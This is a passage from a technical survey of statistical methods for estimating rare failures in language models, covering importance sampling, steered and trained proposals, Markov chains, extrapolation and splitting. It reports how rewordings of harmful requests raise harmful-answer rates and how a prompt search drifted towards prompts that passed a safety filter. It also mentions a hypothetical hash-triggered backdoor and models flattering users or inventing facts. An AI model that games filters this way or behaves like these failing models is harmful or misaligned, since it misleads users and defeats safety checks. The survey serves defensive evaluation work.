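The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly q, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. A failure with G(y) = 0 would never be sampled, so its probability would be missing from the estimate.

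The best possible proposal is

G*(y) = P(y) · h(y) / q.

The ideal proposal is the original model restricted to its failures, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Every draw is then a failure with weight q, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing q, but a good proposal approximates it by failing often and raising the probability of every failing reply by about the same factor.

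Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two aims in their formula for the variance. Let r be the share of the proposal's draws that fail, and let v be the variance of the weights among the failing draws, divided by the square of their mean. In this notation, their formula gives

relative error = √[(1 − r + v) / (r n)].

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in 100,000 and the proposal produces it in 20% of draws, always with the same weight. The weight is then 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. A sample of 500 draws will contain about 100 failures. Because the weight is constant, v is zero and the relative error is √(0.8/100), or about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 12.5 million draws for the same precision, 25,000 times as many.

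Uneven weights reduce this advantage. If a tenth of the failing draws carried nearly all the weight, v would be about 9, and the error from 500 draws would rise to about 31%.

### Failures that the proposal does not produce

Uneven weights are visible in the sample, but nothing in the sample reveals a type of failure that the proposal almost never produces. Suppose the model in the example can fail in two unrelated ways, by complying openly or by putting the same content in a story, each with a probability of one in 200,000. The proposal complies openly in 20% of draws and never writes the story. The 500 draws will again contain about 100 failures with equal weights, but each weight is now 0.000025. The estimate will be about one in 200,000, half the true value, and its calculated error will still be 9%. More draws from the same proposal would reduce the calculated error without correcting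 the estimate.

This proposal breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate, but meeting the condition may not help. If the proposal instead writes the story once in a million draws, and the original model writes it five times as often, each appearance has a weight of 5. In about 1,999 of every 2,000 samples of 500 draws, the story doesn't appear and the estimate is about half the true probability. In the remaining sample, it appears once and the estimate is about one in 100, which is a thousand times too high. The average over all 2,000 samples is correct, but a tester normally takes only one sample.

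Mixing the original model into the proposal limits the overestimates. If a fraction a of all replies come from the original model, no weight can exceed 1/a. But these replies would hardly help a tester find the story, because the original model writes it only once in 200,000 draws.

Longer replies make the weights harder to control. A reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models compound. If every ratio were 1.1, a reply of 100 tokens would have a weight of about 14,000.

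False alarms also distort the estimate more. In the example, the original model nearly always refuses and the proposal refuses in about 80% of draws, so an ordinary refusal has an average weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 draws, the estimate rises by about 0.0025, which is 250 times the true probability.

### Proposals made by steering

Angell and colleagues began with plain sampling. The gap between one reply and 10,000 appeared in all five models they tested on the 313 harmful requests.

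| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the number of draws. The larger Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in smaller samples, but more after about 1,000 draws per request.

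To estimate the individual probabilities with less computation, the researchers used a steered version of each model as its proposal. Activation steering shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes, and here it made refusals less likely. Two settings keep the proposal close to the original model. At each token, the proposal can blend the steered model's probabilities with the original's. After a chosen number of tokens, it can also switch entirely to the original model, which makes every later ratio in the weight exactly 1. This switch suits refusals because the opening words usually determine whether a reply will be a refusal.

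A standard procedure called the cross-entropy method chooses the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point. It draws trial replies under many random settings, keeps the harmful ones and selects the setting that maximises

Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ) · ln G(yᵢ).

Here the weights correct for the random settings that produced the trial replies. The selected setting therefore gives high probability to harmful replies in proportion to how often the original model would give them, which brings it as close as possible to the ideal proposal. The researchers selected one proposal per model using a tenth of the requests, then used it for all of them. Stronger steering produced more harmful replies but also a greater mismatch with the original model. In all five models, the selected setting gave a smaller squared error than the other steering strengths they tried.

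With 1,000 draws per request, most reweighted estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain draws. Angell and colleagues report that 500 draws can be enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. They put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times, which is also the ratio between the 10,000 plain draws in their reference and the 500 to 1,000 from the proposal.

The reference is less reliable for the rarest failures, as the researchers acknowledge. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the reference's ten thousand plain draws contain only one failure on average. The main comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference draws contained no failure. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, the reference value must be at least ten times too high. When the two estimates disagree about such rare failures, the comparison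 can't show which is wrong. Some of the reweighted estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and have no independent check.

The method also worked on harmless questions. The researchers gave two models small sets of leading questions and estimated how often the models flattered the user's opinions or invented facts, such as the mating habits of the fictitious Pacific tree octopus. Reweighting was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

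Steering requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most leading models. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that do not reason before they answer. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning models by including the reasoning when calculating each sample's weight, but thousands of extra tokens would probably make the weights much more uneven.

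### The effect of harmless rewording

Because these estimates needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could examine how much a probability depends on the exact wording of a prompt. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were meant to resemble the ways users might ask the same thing, not to defeat refusals, but they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 9 in 10 million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

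Plain sampling confirmed that harmful answers were more likely for the rewordings with the highest estimated probability of producing them. For each of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 replies to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

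An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be badly misleading about the request in general. If users chose at random among the 25 rewordings of the Phi-4 request, the worst one alone would bring the average probability to at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. For a request like this, most of the risk comes from a few wordings with a high elicitation probability, and very little from rare outputs to the original. Angell and colleagues conclude that a single-prompt estimate is a poor guide to behaviour after release. They then combine many such estimates into a forecast for unseen prompts.

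### Proposals made by training

Steering needs examples of the behaviour, and tuning the steering needs some harmful samples. For the rarest failures, a tester may have neither. Yang and colleagues instead train a proposal without any examples of the failure. The proposal is a copy of the original model with its weights changed from θ to θ + δ, and training searches for a good δ. The training method RePULSe also trains a proposal to find a model's bad replies, but uses it to correct the model. Yang and colleagues keep the original model fixed and use the proposal only to estimate the probability that the model fails.

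At each step, the program draws a batch of replies from the current proposal and adjusts δ to increase

average over the batch of [S(y) − λ · R(y)].

The score S guides the proposal towards the event. It has to be informative even for replies in which the event doesn't happen, because at first almost all replies are like this. If the event is the appearance of a certain token, S is the average log-probability of that token over all positions in the reply. Training can raise this average long before the token first appears.

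R penalises the proposal for moving away from the original model. It adds up, over the positions t in the reply, the difference between the two models' predictions for the next token u:

R(y) = Σₜ Σᵤ G(u | y before t) · ln[G(u | y before t) / P(u | y before t)].

The inner sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as the proposal concentrates on tokens that the original thinks unlikely.

The setting λ balances the two. If λ is too small, the proposal concentrates on a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimate is too low for the same reason as in the missing-story example. If λ is too large, the event remains rare. The program therefore adjusts λ during training, raising it when the weights in a batch are too uneven and lowering it when they are more even than necessary. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this check cannot detect ways of producing the event that are absent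 from the batch.

They tested the method on more than 300 events in two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was that a particular token appeared within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. One target was " SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known glitch token. After the words "Once upon a time", GPT-2 Small writes it within ten tokens about once in 3 million runs.

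Researchers can measure the true probabilities of such events without ever seeing the target token. At each position in an ordinary reply, the model assigns some probability to the target coming next. Researchers add up these probabilities until the target appears or the reply ends, then average the totals over many replies. The average is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the target appears at all. About a million ordinary replies were enough to estimate the probability of the rarest Gemma-2 event, about one in a billion, to within roughly 1.3%. Counting appearances would have taken about 100 billion replies to get within even 10%.

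For ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained proposal typically needed 349 draws of ten tokens each to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed about 87 million. Training the proposal takes far longer than drawing from it. With training included, the method took about 230 seconds on one graphics processor, while plain sampling would have taken more than four and a half days, so the method was about 1,750 times faster. For events in this probability range, the average speedup stayed above 800 times across all three reply lengths and every accuracy target shown.

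Other events gave smaller gains. With training included, the largest gain was 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover more ways for the event to happen. For a fairly common ordered event, with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, training raised the method's computation to about 59 times that of plain sampling. For single tokens of similar rarity, estimates for Gemma-2 took about four times as many draws as those for GPT-2.

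Yang and colleagues measured errors in factors of ten because the usual measure, squared relative error, can favour a method that misses the event. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. In one of their tests, squared relative error showed the largest improvement over plain sampling for the event with the worst estimates, most of which were far too low.

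Importance sampling isn't needed to find the probability of a single token, because the shortcut takes less compute and is more accurate. The researchers deliberately left the shortcut out of their comparison so that single tokens could stand in for events that have no shortcut. Whether the results apply to dangerous behaviour depends largely on the score S. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete data, Yang and colleagues suggest a score that favours the deletion command, because the failure cannot happen without it, but they have not tested an event like this. If the score leaves out one way of failing, the penalty R cannot make up for it.

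### Sampling with a Markov chain

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reaches rare replies without building a proposal model. The program starts with an ordinary reply and changes it repeatedly. At each step, it cuts the current reply at a random point, has the model write a new ending and compares the old and new versions by a score φ. It accepts the new version with probability

min(1, e^(b · (φ_new − φ_old))),

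where b sets the strength of the bias towards high scores. The model's own probabilities do not appear in this rule because the model writes each new ending, which already accounts for them. After enough steps, the sequence of replies, called a Markov chain, visits each reply in proportion to P(y) · e^(b · φ(y)).

The program increases b in stages, then combines the replies from all the stages with some ordinary draws and reweights them all to remove the bias. The method needs only the model's text, not its weights or token probabilities, so outsiders could use it on any service that lets them continue a partial reply.

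The researchers tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. One of their rare events was text rated very hard to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain draws, the chain reached replies that were orders of magnitude rarer than those the plain draws reached. Many of the least readable replies repeated the same syllable dozens of times. The model gave these replies a high probability, even though they were nothing like the stories in its training data. The method therefore also exposed a fault that few people would have thought to look for.

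No independent measurement exists for the rarest replies. When the researchers doubled the number of steps, some estimates at the extremes changed by almost their full value. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially.

Yang and colleagues later tried the same method on five of their single-token events in GPT-2 Small. They used their own score S to guide the chain and gave it 38% more computing time than the trained proposal used, including the time spent training it.

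| True probability | Estimate from the trained proposal | Estimate from the Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 11 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
| 12 in 100 million | 9.4 in 100 million | 0 |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 1.3 in 100 million | 0 |

The chain never reached the three rarest events. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small changes it makes at each step, which may not lead to an isolated group of failing replies. The bias may also have been too weak. It made the most common event only 1.7 times as frequent as in ordinary sampling and the next most common about six times as frequent, whereas the trained proposal produced every event in at least 17% of draws. Yang and colleagues used the same series of bias strengths for every event, so a stronger bias might have worked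 better. They also warn that a chain can miss the event entirely and still pass the standard test of whether it has run for long enough.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have versions of a model with less safety training, in which harmful answers are common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use such a version without calculating any weights. They create a series of intermediate models by blending the scores, or logits, that the two versions give to each possible next token:

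logits(α) = α · logits(original) + (1 − α) · logits(less safe version).

The blended model is the less safe version at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The researchers measure how often it complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they fit a line to these points and extend it to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, for example, the line would predict a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

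Importance sampling would give the right answer on average with any proposal that covers all the failures, whereas extrapolation does so only if the line stays straight beyond the measured points. With 100 runs at each α, those points seldom go much below 1%, so predicting a probability of one in 100,000 extends the line across three orders of magnitude. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. However, extrapolation has no weights that can become uneven, so it could suit long conversations or entire testing procedures that end in a pass or a failure.

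The test of extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that rarely refuses, with 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. Only requests that the original model never complied with in 100 runs were kept. These were divided into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 runs. AUROC measured how well each method's estimates separated the groups. It is the chance that a random request from the group with at least one compliance gets a higher estimate than a random request from the other group. Extrapolation separated them as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs.

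This result is useful to a developer who wants to know which prompts need attention, but it doesn't measure how accurate the estimated rates are. If every estimate were a hundred times too high, the order of the requests and the score would stay the same. The test also puts plain sampling at a disadvantage, because nearly every request has zero failures in a small sample, and requests tied at zero can't be ranked. Pernice and Aranguri compare some individual predictions with the rate from 100,000 runs, but their headline figure comes from the sorting test.

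Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test. But the importance sampling drew its replies directly from the less safe version, without the blending, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep their weights even. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach would do better if both were well tuned.

### Why the reported savings are not comparable

The methods cannot be ranked by their savings of 10 to 20 times, 30 times and over 800 times, because each figure compares a different quantity and the events differ greatly in rarity.

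| Work | Reported saving over plain sampling | What the saving measures | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10 to 20 times | Draws needed to reproduce estimates from 10,000 plain draws | About 1 in 10,000, imprecisely |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Up to 30 times | Runs needed to sort prompts equally well | About 1 in 100,000, for individual examples |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 800 times | Computing time, including training, to bring 95% of estimates within a chosen factor of the truth | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens |
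| *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* | No single figure | Width of error ranges for the same number of generated tokens | About 1 in 100,000, in the later test by Yang and colleagues |

Rarity alone could produce differences as large as these. If a proposal fails in 20% of draws and the failing draws have equal weights, it needs 500 draws for a 9% error, whatever the original probability of failure. For the same error, plain sampling needs about 125,000 draws if that probability is one in 1,000, and 12.5 million if it is one in 100,000. Equally good proposals would therefore reduce the number of draws by a factor of 250 in the first case and 25,000 in the second.

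The most rigorous checks concern events that are easy to verify and mostly harmless. The shortcut for single tokens doesn't work for harmful replies, because a reply can only be judged as a whole, so their true probability has to be measured by plain sampling. If a failure has a probability of one in 10 million, measuring it with a relative error of 50% would take about 40 million runs of a single prompt. This is too much compute for routine testing, but a developer could do it for a few prompts on a small model to check whether reweighted estimates of harmful replies are still accurate at that level.

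## Estimating how often rare prompts cause a failure

Yang and colleagues fix the prompt on purpose, because this isolates the problem of finding rare replies, but they note that the risk after release may average over many prompts. To estimate that average, a tester has to let the prompt vary and draw it from a stated input distribution. The target is then the whole sum Σ D(x) · q(x). Testers often set the temperature to zero, so that each prompt either always fails or never fails. The sum then shrinks to the combined frequency of the failing prompts:

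P(failure) = Σ D(x), summed over the prompts x that fail.

### Finding failures and measuring how common they are

Suppose a red team finds 50 prompts that make a model give dangerous instructions. These could be the only failing prompts that users will send, or there could be billions more. The team can't tell which from its search, because it chooses prompts for their chance of causing a failure and ignores how often users would write them. Even if the team knew how often users send those 50 prompts, their combined frequency would only be a lower limit on the failure rate.

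*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind paper, measured how much harder it is to estimate how often an agent fails than to find a failure. It tested agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated human body standing. The input was the shape of the track or the body's starting pose, and a failure was a crash or a fall. A typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 attempts. Its training had taken fewer than 300,000 attempts, and even a random test of 300,000 attempts would have had about a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

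The researchers trained a network to predict f(x), the probability of failure from starting situation x. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide examples, so the network learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. To search for a failure, the program drew many random starting situations and ran the agent only from the one with the highest prediction. Finding a failure this way took a median of 33 attempts instead of 110,000 for the humanoid, and 5 instead of 1,000 for the car.

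To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, with a proposal based on the same predictions. The same start can lead to a fall on one attempt and not on the next, so the variance of the estimate depends on

Σ D(x)² · f(x) / G(x),

where G is the proposal. This is smallest when G(x) is proportional to D(x) · √f(x). To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the method needed 15,000 attempts for the humanoid, against 510,000 with plain sampling. For the car it needed 750 against 11,000. The saving for the humanoid was therefore about 3,100-fold for finding a failure but only 34-fold for estimating the rate. A search can stop at one failure, while an estimate has to sample every common kind of failure in known proportions.

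Both uses rely on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one. The researchers also replayed the exact starting situations that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent, none of these situations caused a fall any more. Training had corrected those failures, but the agent still fell from other starting positions.

Robot developers also need many runs to observe rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling for a robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, because collecting 100 failures by plain sampling would take about 280,000 runs.

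### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. Let S(x) be a score for how severe the model's behaviour is on prompt x, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K be rising thresholds, the last of which marks the failure. A prompt that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

P(S ≥ L_K) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_{K−1}).

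Suppose the failure is a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens, and the score is the reply's length.

1. It draws 1,000 prompts from the input distribution, runs the model on each and records the lengths of the replies.
2. It finds the length that the longest 10% of replies reach, say 500 tokens, and makes this the first threshold. It discards the 900 prompts with shorter replies.
3. It makes 900 new prompts by changing the 100 survivors slightly, keeping a change only if the new reply also has at least 500 tokens.
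4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000, raising the threshold each time. Once more than 10% of a set reach 20,000 tokens, it counts them and stops.

If four thresholds are each passed by 10% of the samples and 30% of the last set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000:

| Threshold | Share of the current set that reaches it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
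| 500 tokens | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 2,500 tokens | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 7,000 tokens | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20,000 tokens (the failure) | 30% | 3 in 100,000 |

This takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 runs. If the samples in each set were independent, the relative error would be

√[4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) + 0.7/(0.3 × 1,000)] ≈ 20%.

Plain sampling would need about 870,000 runs to reach the same precision. The real error of splitting is larger than 20% because prompts descended from the same survivor resemble one another.

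The 10% pass rate is a compromise. A very low pass rate makes every step a rare-event problem of its own, and a very high one requires too many steps (*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, 2026). With a pass rate of one in 1,000, only about one member of a set of 1,000 would pass. Reaching a probability of 3 in 100,000 would take about 15 steps if the pass rate were 50%.

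Step 3 needs an extra condition, which separates splitting from an ordinary search. If the program accepted every change that kept the reply long enough, the surviving prompts could drift towards ones that hardly ever occur in the input distribution, and the pass rates would no longer measure anything about that distribution. The program therefore treats the changes as steps of a Markov chain. If each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the program accepts a move from x to x′ with probability min(1, D(x′)/D(x)) when x′ reaches the threshold, and rejects it otherwise. After enough moves, the set is a sample from the input distribution restricted to prompts above the threshold, as the formula requires.

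Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles pass through a material. Engineers use a version called subset simulation to study the safety of structures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) applied splitting to neural networks. The first test used 500 statements about the behaviour of a small network that judged whether two cars would collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of the statements were false for at least one input and that the other 328 held for every input. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172. Plain sampling missed eight of them even with 10 billion draws, and it took about three minutes per statement, compared with three seconds for splitting.

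Splitting can also estimate how often random noise changes an image classifier's answer. For a network with about 2 million weights, its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them. Splitting needed more moves at each threshold for images with more pixels, which suggests that long prompts could also need more computation.

Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier while it trained to resist noise of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors became rarer under noise of up to 0.2, but under noise of up to 0.3 the classifier began to get worse again after about 20 passes through the data. Training against one range of noise therefore helped somewhat beyond that range, but not reliably.

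Splitting can't prove that a failure is impossible. If no input fails, the program would keep raising the threshold forever, so the researchers stop it once the running estimate drops below a chosen floor and report zero. They also point out that the probability may be the wrong measure when an adversary chooses the inputs, since the adversary needs only one that fails.

### When the score gives no warning

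Splitting works only if the score rises before the failure happens. With a yes-or-no judge, 1,000 harmless replies all score zero, so there is no top 10% to keep. This is why *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* learned from weaker agents instead of using subset simulation.

Even a graded score may not help, because splitting also needs similar prompts to have similar scores. Ziegler's hypothetical model misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with enough zeros. The harmfulness of its replies stays at zero until the trigger appears, so that score can't guide splitting towards the trigger. A tester who knew about the hash could instead score prompts by the number of leading zeros in their hashes. This score is graded, but the smallest change to a prompt scrambles the whole hash, so altering a prompt with 20 zeros would be no more likely to produce one with 21 than picking a new prompt at random.

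A score is most misleading when it predicts some kinds of failure but not others. If the prompts near one kind of failing prompt all have mild scores, the program will probably discard that whole region at an early threshold. The estimate will then be too low, with nothing in the results to show it, as happens when an importance sampling proposal misses one kind of failure.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the design of the intermediate events matters. In a test with altered images of handwritten digits, a standard version of subset simulation estimated the average failure probability at 9.6 in 1,000, when the true value was 4.0 in 1,000. The paper's version, which learns its score from examples of normal and failing inputs, came very close to the true value.

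There is no obvious scale for how close a language model's reply is to a harmful one. Wang and colleagues tried several ways to compute a score from a judge model's internal activity as it processed each reply. Estimates using one score that had worked for the digits were off by 57% on average, while those using the best score were off by 2.6%. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% figure shows close agreement with an imprecise reference. The method also needs labelled failures to correct for the score's mistakes. When the researchers used the same correction for a different style of attack, the error was about 42%.

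Liu and colleagues use a related idea for a fixed prompt, repeatedly shifting their samples towards partly written replies where the model's internal activity suggests that a failure is coming. Searching over whole prompts is harder. Parulekar and Liu tested importance sampling over prompts on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, it often found no trigger and gave an estimate of zero.

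### Learning which prompts cause mistakes

The cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to tune a steered model, can also learn a distribution over prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, did this with nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions. Models answer such problems correctly so often that ordinary test scores barely distinguish between them. Each model answered every problem several times, and the paper counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

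At first, every value in every slot of the template is equally likely. The program draws a batch of problems and keeps those the model gets wrong. For each value j of a slot, it then calculates

new probability of j = (total weight of failures that contain j) / (total weight of all failures),

where the weight is D(x)/G(x), as in importance sampling. It moves a tenth of the way from the old probabilities to the new ones, so that a few chance failures don't dominate, and repeats this for ten rounds. Finally, it mixes in some of the original distribution to limit the weights and makes a reweighted estimate.

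This works because a few values cause most of the mistakes. On a problem template about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's mistakes occurred when a field had an area of 35.

For failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, most estimates had a relative error between 1% and 4%. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.0614% of the versions of one template, with a relative error of about 1%. Plain sampling would have needed nearly 16 million problems for that precision, about 16 times as many as this method used. Across all settings, plain sampling would have needed up to 156 times as many problems, but in many settings it would have needed less than five times as many, and in a few this method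 gave no reduction.

With a single answer per problem instead of a majority vote, mistakes are more scattered and the method has less to learn from. Voting also lowers the failure rate. Qwen's rate on the same template was 0.15% with four votes and 0.0614% with sixteen, so neither figure is the chance that a user who asks once gets a wrong answer.

The method also updates its distribution only when a batch contains outright failures. In nine combinations of model and template, the researchers found no failure in 100,000 problems and made no detailed estimate. The lowest rate they did estimate was about one in 6,000, well above the one in 100,000 that "five nines" means. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the more general form of the method, which approaches the failure through a series of increasingly rare intermediate regions. That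 form would allow estimates of rarer failures, but it requires a graded score, whereas a maths answer is only right or wrong.

### Prompts made from random numbers

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to prompts that have no template. Their method, RARETRAP, starts by drawing 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model called the surrogate, and RARETRAP replaces each point with the nearest token. The resulting 40 tokens are the prompt, and they need not form a sentence.

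The probability of every set of 200 numbers is known exactly, so the program can change the numbers slightly, compare the old and new probabilities, and accept or reject the change as splitting requires. The program needs only the tested model's replies, so it also works on models that outsiders can use only through a paid service.

The researchers chose two failures with natural graded scores. One was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The other was extreme repetition, with a score of

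1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄,

where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the reply that are distinct. A score near 1 means that the model is repeating itself almost endlessly, and the threshold for failure was 0.99.

In one test on Qwen3-14B, the successive thresholds for repetition were 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646, and 10% of the samples at each stage passed. In the last set of samples, all above 0.646, 41% reached 0.99. The estimated probability of failure is therefore 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000, and the estimate took 3,700 runs of the model. The jump from 0.646 to 0.99 suggests that moderately repetitive replies easily turn into endless ones, so a rising repetition score is a warning sign of the failure.

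All ten open-weight models showed both failures. On the same distribution of prompts, the share of prompts that led to a 20,000-token reply ranged from about 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In 16 of the 40 tests of these models, the failure was so common that the program could estimate its rate just by counting how often it occurred in the first 200 replies.

The two frontier models were tested only for long replies. With GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, about 1.3% of prompts led to 20,000 tokens of output, nearly always because hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance before any visible answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was about 3 in 10,000. Anthropic's safety filter affects this estimate. It blocked 73% of the original prompts but only about 30% of the fourth set, as the program moved towards prompts that got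 through.

The researchers compared splitting with plain sampling in four settings, and the average estimates agreed within the statistical uncertainty. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures. They also acknowledge that ties could bias the estimate. If 15% of replies reach a threshold because many have exactly the same length, the program still counts the step as 10%, which makes the estimate a third too low.

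### Choosing the input distribution

Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and this had a large effect on the results. For five of the models, the estimated shares of prompts that led to a 20,000-token reply were:

| Model | Prompts built from the model's own embeddings | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
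| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Eshra and colleagues do not treat this as error in the estimates, because each surrogate defines a different input distribution. They describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The 1.3% figure for GPT-5.4 is therefore useful for comparing models on the same prompts or checking whether a repair has made a failure rarer, but it doesn't mean that one in 77 users gets no answer.

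Even a comparison between models may depend on the prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, with sixteen votes, gpt-oss-20b failed slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template (0.025% against 0.033%) but nearly eight times as often on another (2.55% against 0.335%). A single value in a template can also strongly affect the rate. In the juggling problem, the template chooses equally among 31 fractions for the blue balls, and 2/7 accounts for 82% of the failures. The failure rate would be about 25 times as high if every user asked about 2/7, and about a fifth as high if nobody did.

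Estimating failures from misuse also requires an assumption about how many users are attackers. Wang and colleagues call this share η and assume that other users almost never cause a failure, so the overall rate is roughly η times the attackers' success rate. In their tests, attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so with one attacker per 1,000 users the overall rate would be between 5 and 25 in 100,000. This rate is low almost entirely because the chosen η is small. If the true share of attackers were ten times as large, the failure rate would be too, however accurately the tester had measured everything else.

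Replayed conversations from real users avoid most of this guesswork, but they don't suit splitting well. The acceptance rule depends on how likely a slightly altered message is relative to the original, and a developer drawing from a store of real messages has no formula for that ratio. Templates and random vectors provide the formula but are less realistic. A language model trained to imitate users could in principle produce realistic messages and give each one an exact probability, but those probabilities would be least reliable for unusual messages, which matter most for a rare trigger.

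## Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A forecast needs only a random sample of prompts and a measure of how close the model came to failing on each, such as the elicitation probability q. Splitting also requires a formula for how likely each prompt is. Even if none of 1,000 test prompts produces a dangerous answer, one may have a q of one in a million and another a q of one in a trillion. The spread of these values gives some indication of how high q will go among a million prompts.

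### The worst of n prompts

Let F(t) be the share of prompts in the input distribution whose elicitation probability is at most t. If n prompts are independent draws, the chance that all of them stay at or below t is F(t)ⁿ. The chance that at least one exceeds it is therefore

P(highest q > t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ,

which Angell and colleagues also used to extend their single-prompt estimates to unseen prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 has a q above 10%, for example, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of a million prompts will almost certainly include one.

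Let Q(n) be the value that one prompt in n exceeds. The worst of n prompts exceeds Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%, so Q(n) is a typical value for the worst prompt in a deployment of n prompts.

The highest q in a test of m prompts is a poor guide to Q(n) when n is much larger than m. If test and deployment prompts come from the same population, each of the m + n prompts is equally likely to be the worst. With 1,000 test prompts and a million deployment prompts, there is a 99.9% chance that the worst one appears after release. Estimating F from the observed shares doesn't help, because no test prompt exceeds the highest observed value. The estimate of F there is therefore 1, and the formula gives 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for any n.

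### What extreme value theory adds

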